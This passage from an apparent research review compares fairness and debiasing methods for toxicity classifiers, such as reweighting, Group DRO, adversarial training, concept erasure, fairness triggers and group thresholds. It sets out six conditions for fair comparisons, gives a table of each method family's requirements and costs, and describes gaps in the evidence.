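A comparison that supports a choice between methods should meet these conditions:

1. **Equal effort.** Every method, including standard training, gets the same number of settings and seeds. If ordinary runs average a disparity of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the best of 20 has a disparity of about 0.09. A method that reports the best of 20 settings has to beat 0.09.
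2. **One selection rule.** Researchers choose all the models on validation data by the same criterion. The experiments with fairness triggers did not meet this condition.
3. **Matched points.** The results show accuracy at equal fairness and fairness at equal accuracy, preferably as full curves.
4. **Separate errors.** Each group has its own false positive and false negative rates, with the number of texts behind each. Otherwise a rate based on 11 harmless tweets looks as solid as one based on 10,000.
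5. **Trivial baselines.** The results include a classifier that flags nothing and one that flags everything.
6. **An independent test.** At least one measure is one that none of the methods optimizes, and at least one test set has labels from different annotators.

The choice of measure alone can reverse the ranking of two debiasing methods. In Surana's tests, reweighting raised BPSN AUC more than Group DRO did for seven of eight identities, but Group DRO left smaller calibration gaps for all eight.

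### The families side by side

The table summarizes what each family of methods requires and how much accuracy it loses. The last column lists the alternatives that researchers have compared with it on the same toxicity data.

| Family | Group information needed | Access to the model | What it equalizes | Main cost found | Compared directly with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or swapped texts | List of identity words | Retraining | How often each identity appears with each label | AUC lower by about 0.01 or less | Weights, penalties on identity words |
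| Weights and Group DRO | Labels for training data; a smaller set for some methods | Retraining | Label frequencies or losses across groups | More missed abuse, less reliable scores | Added or swapped texts |
| Limits on identity words | Word list, or none | Retraining | Influence of identity words | Missed abuse, or false alarms caused by other words | Swapped texts, adversarial training, dialect routing |
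| Adversarial training | Labels for training data | Retraining | Flag rates, or error rates if the adversary receives the true label | Accuracy lower by about 1 point for dialect | Masking, triggers, group thresholds |
| Concept erasure | Labels for the texts used to fit it | Representations | Group means or whole distributions | 2 to 8 points of accuracy for nonlinear erasure of dialect, on sentiment | None known |
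| Fairness triggers | Labels for a tuning set | Gradients, or a substitute model | Flag rates or error rates | 0.6 to 2.2 points of accuracy; missed abuse unknown | Adversarial training, group thresholds |
| Instructions | None | Text input | Scores for swapped groups | Often wider gaps in missed abuse | None known with retraining |
| Group thresholds | Labels for a sample, and the group of every comment | Scores | A chosen error rate | False alarms exchanged for missed abuse | Adversarial training, triggers, abstention |
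| Abstention | None | Scores | Nothing directly | Reviewers' time; some groups benefit less | Group thresholds |
| Dialect routing | Dialect of every flagged tweet | Scores, plus a second classifier | False alarms between dialects | More missed abuse in AAE | Penalties on identity words |
| Relabelling | Dialect of training tweets | Retraining | Labels of equivalent sentences | F1 lower by 0.7 points, perhaps not a real loss | Learned-Mixin, data filters |

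The performance losses in different rows cannot be compared, because they come from different datasets, models and measures. For example, a soft trigger lost 0.6 points on Civil Comments and adversarial training lost 0.9 points on the Founta tweets, but this does not show that triggers are better. Only a few studies test methods from several families together, and these usually include a method the researchers designed themselves, which they have more reason to tune carefully than the others.

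The largest gap in the evidence concerns language models. Ren and colleagues compared models corrected with their method only with uncorrected ones, because they found no other prompting method designed for fair toxicity assessment. Wang and colleagues tested retraining only on encoders such as BERT and instructions only on language models, so their results do not show which would work better on the same model. For erasure, the experiments with AAE predicted sentiment or mentions of other users, so they did not measure how much more hate speech a classifier misses after erasure.
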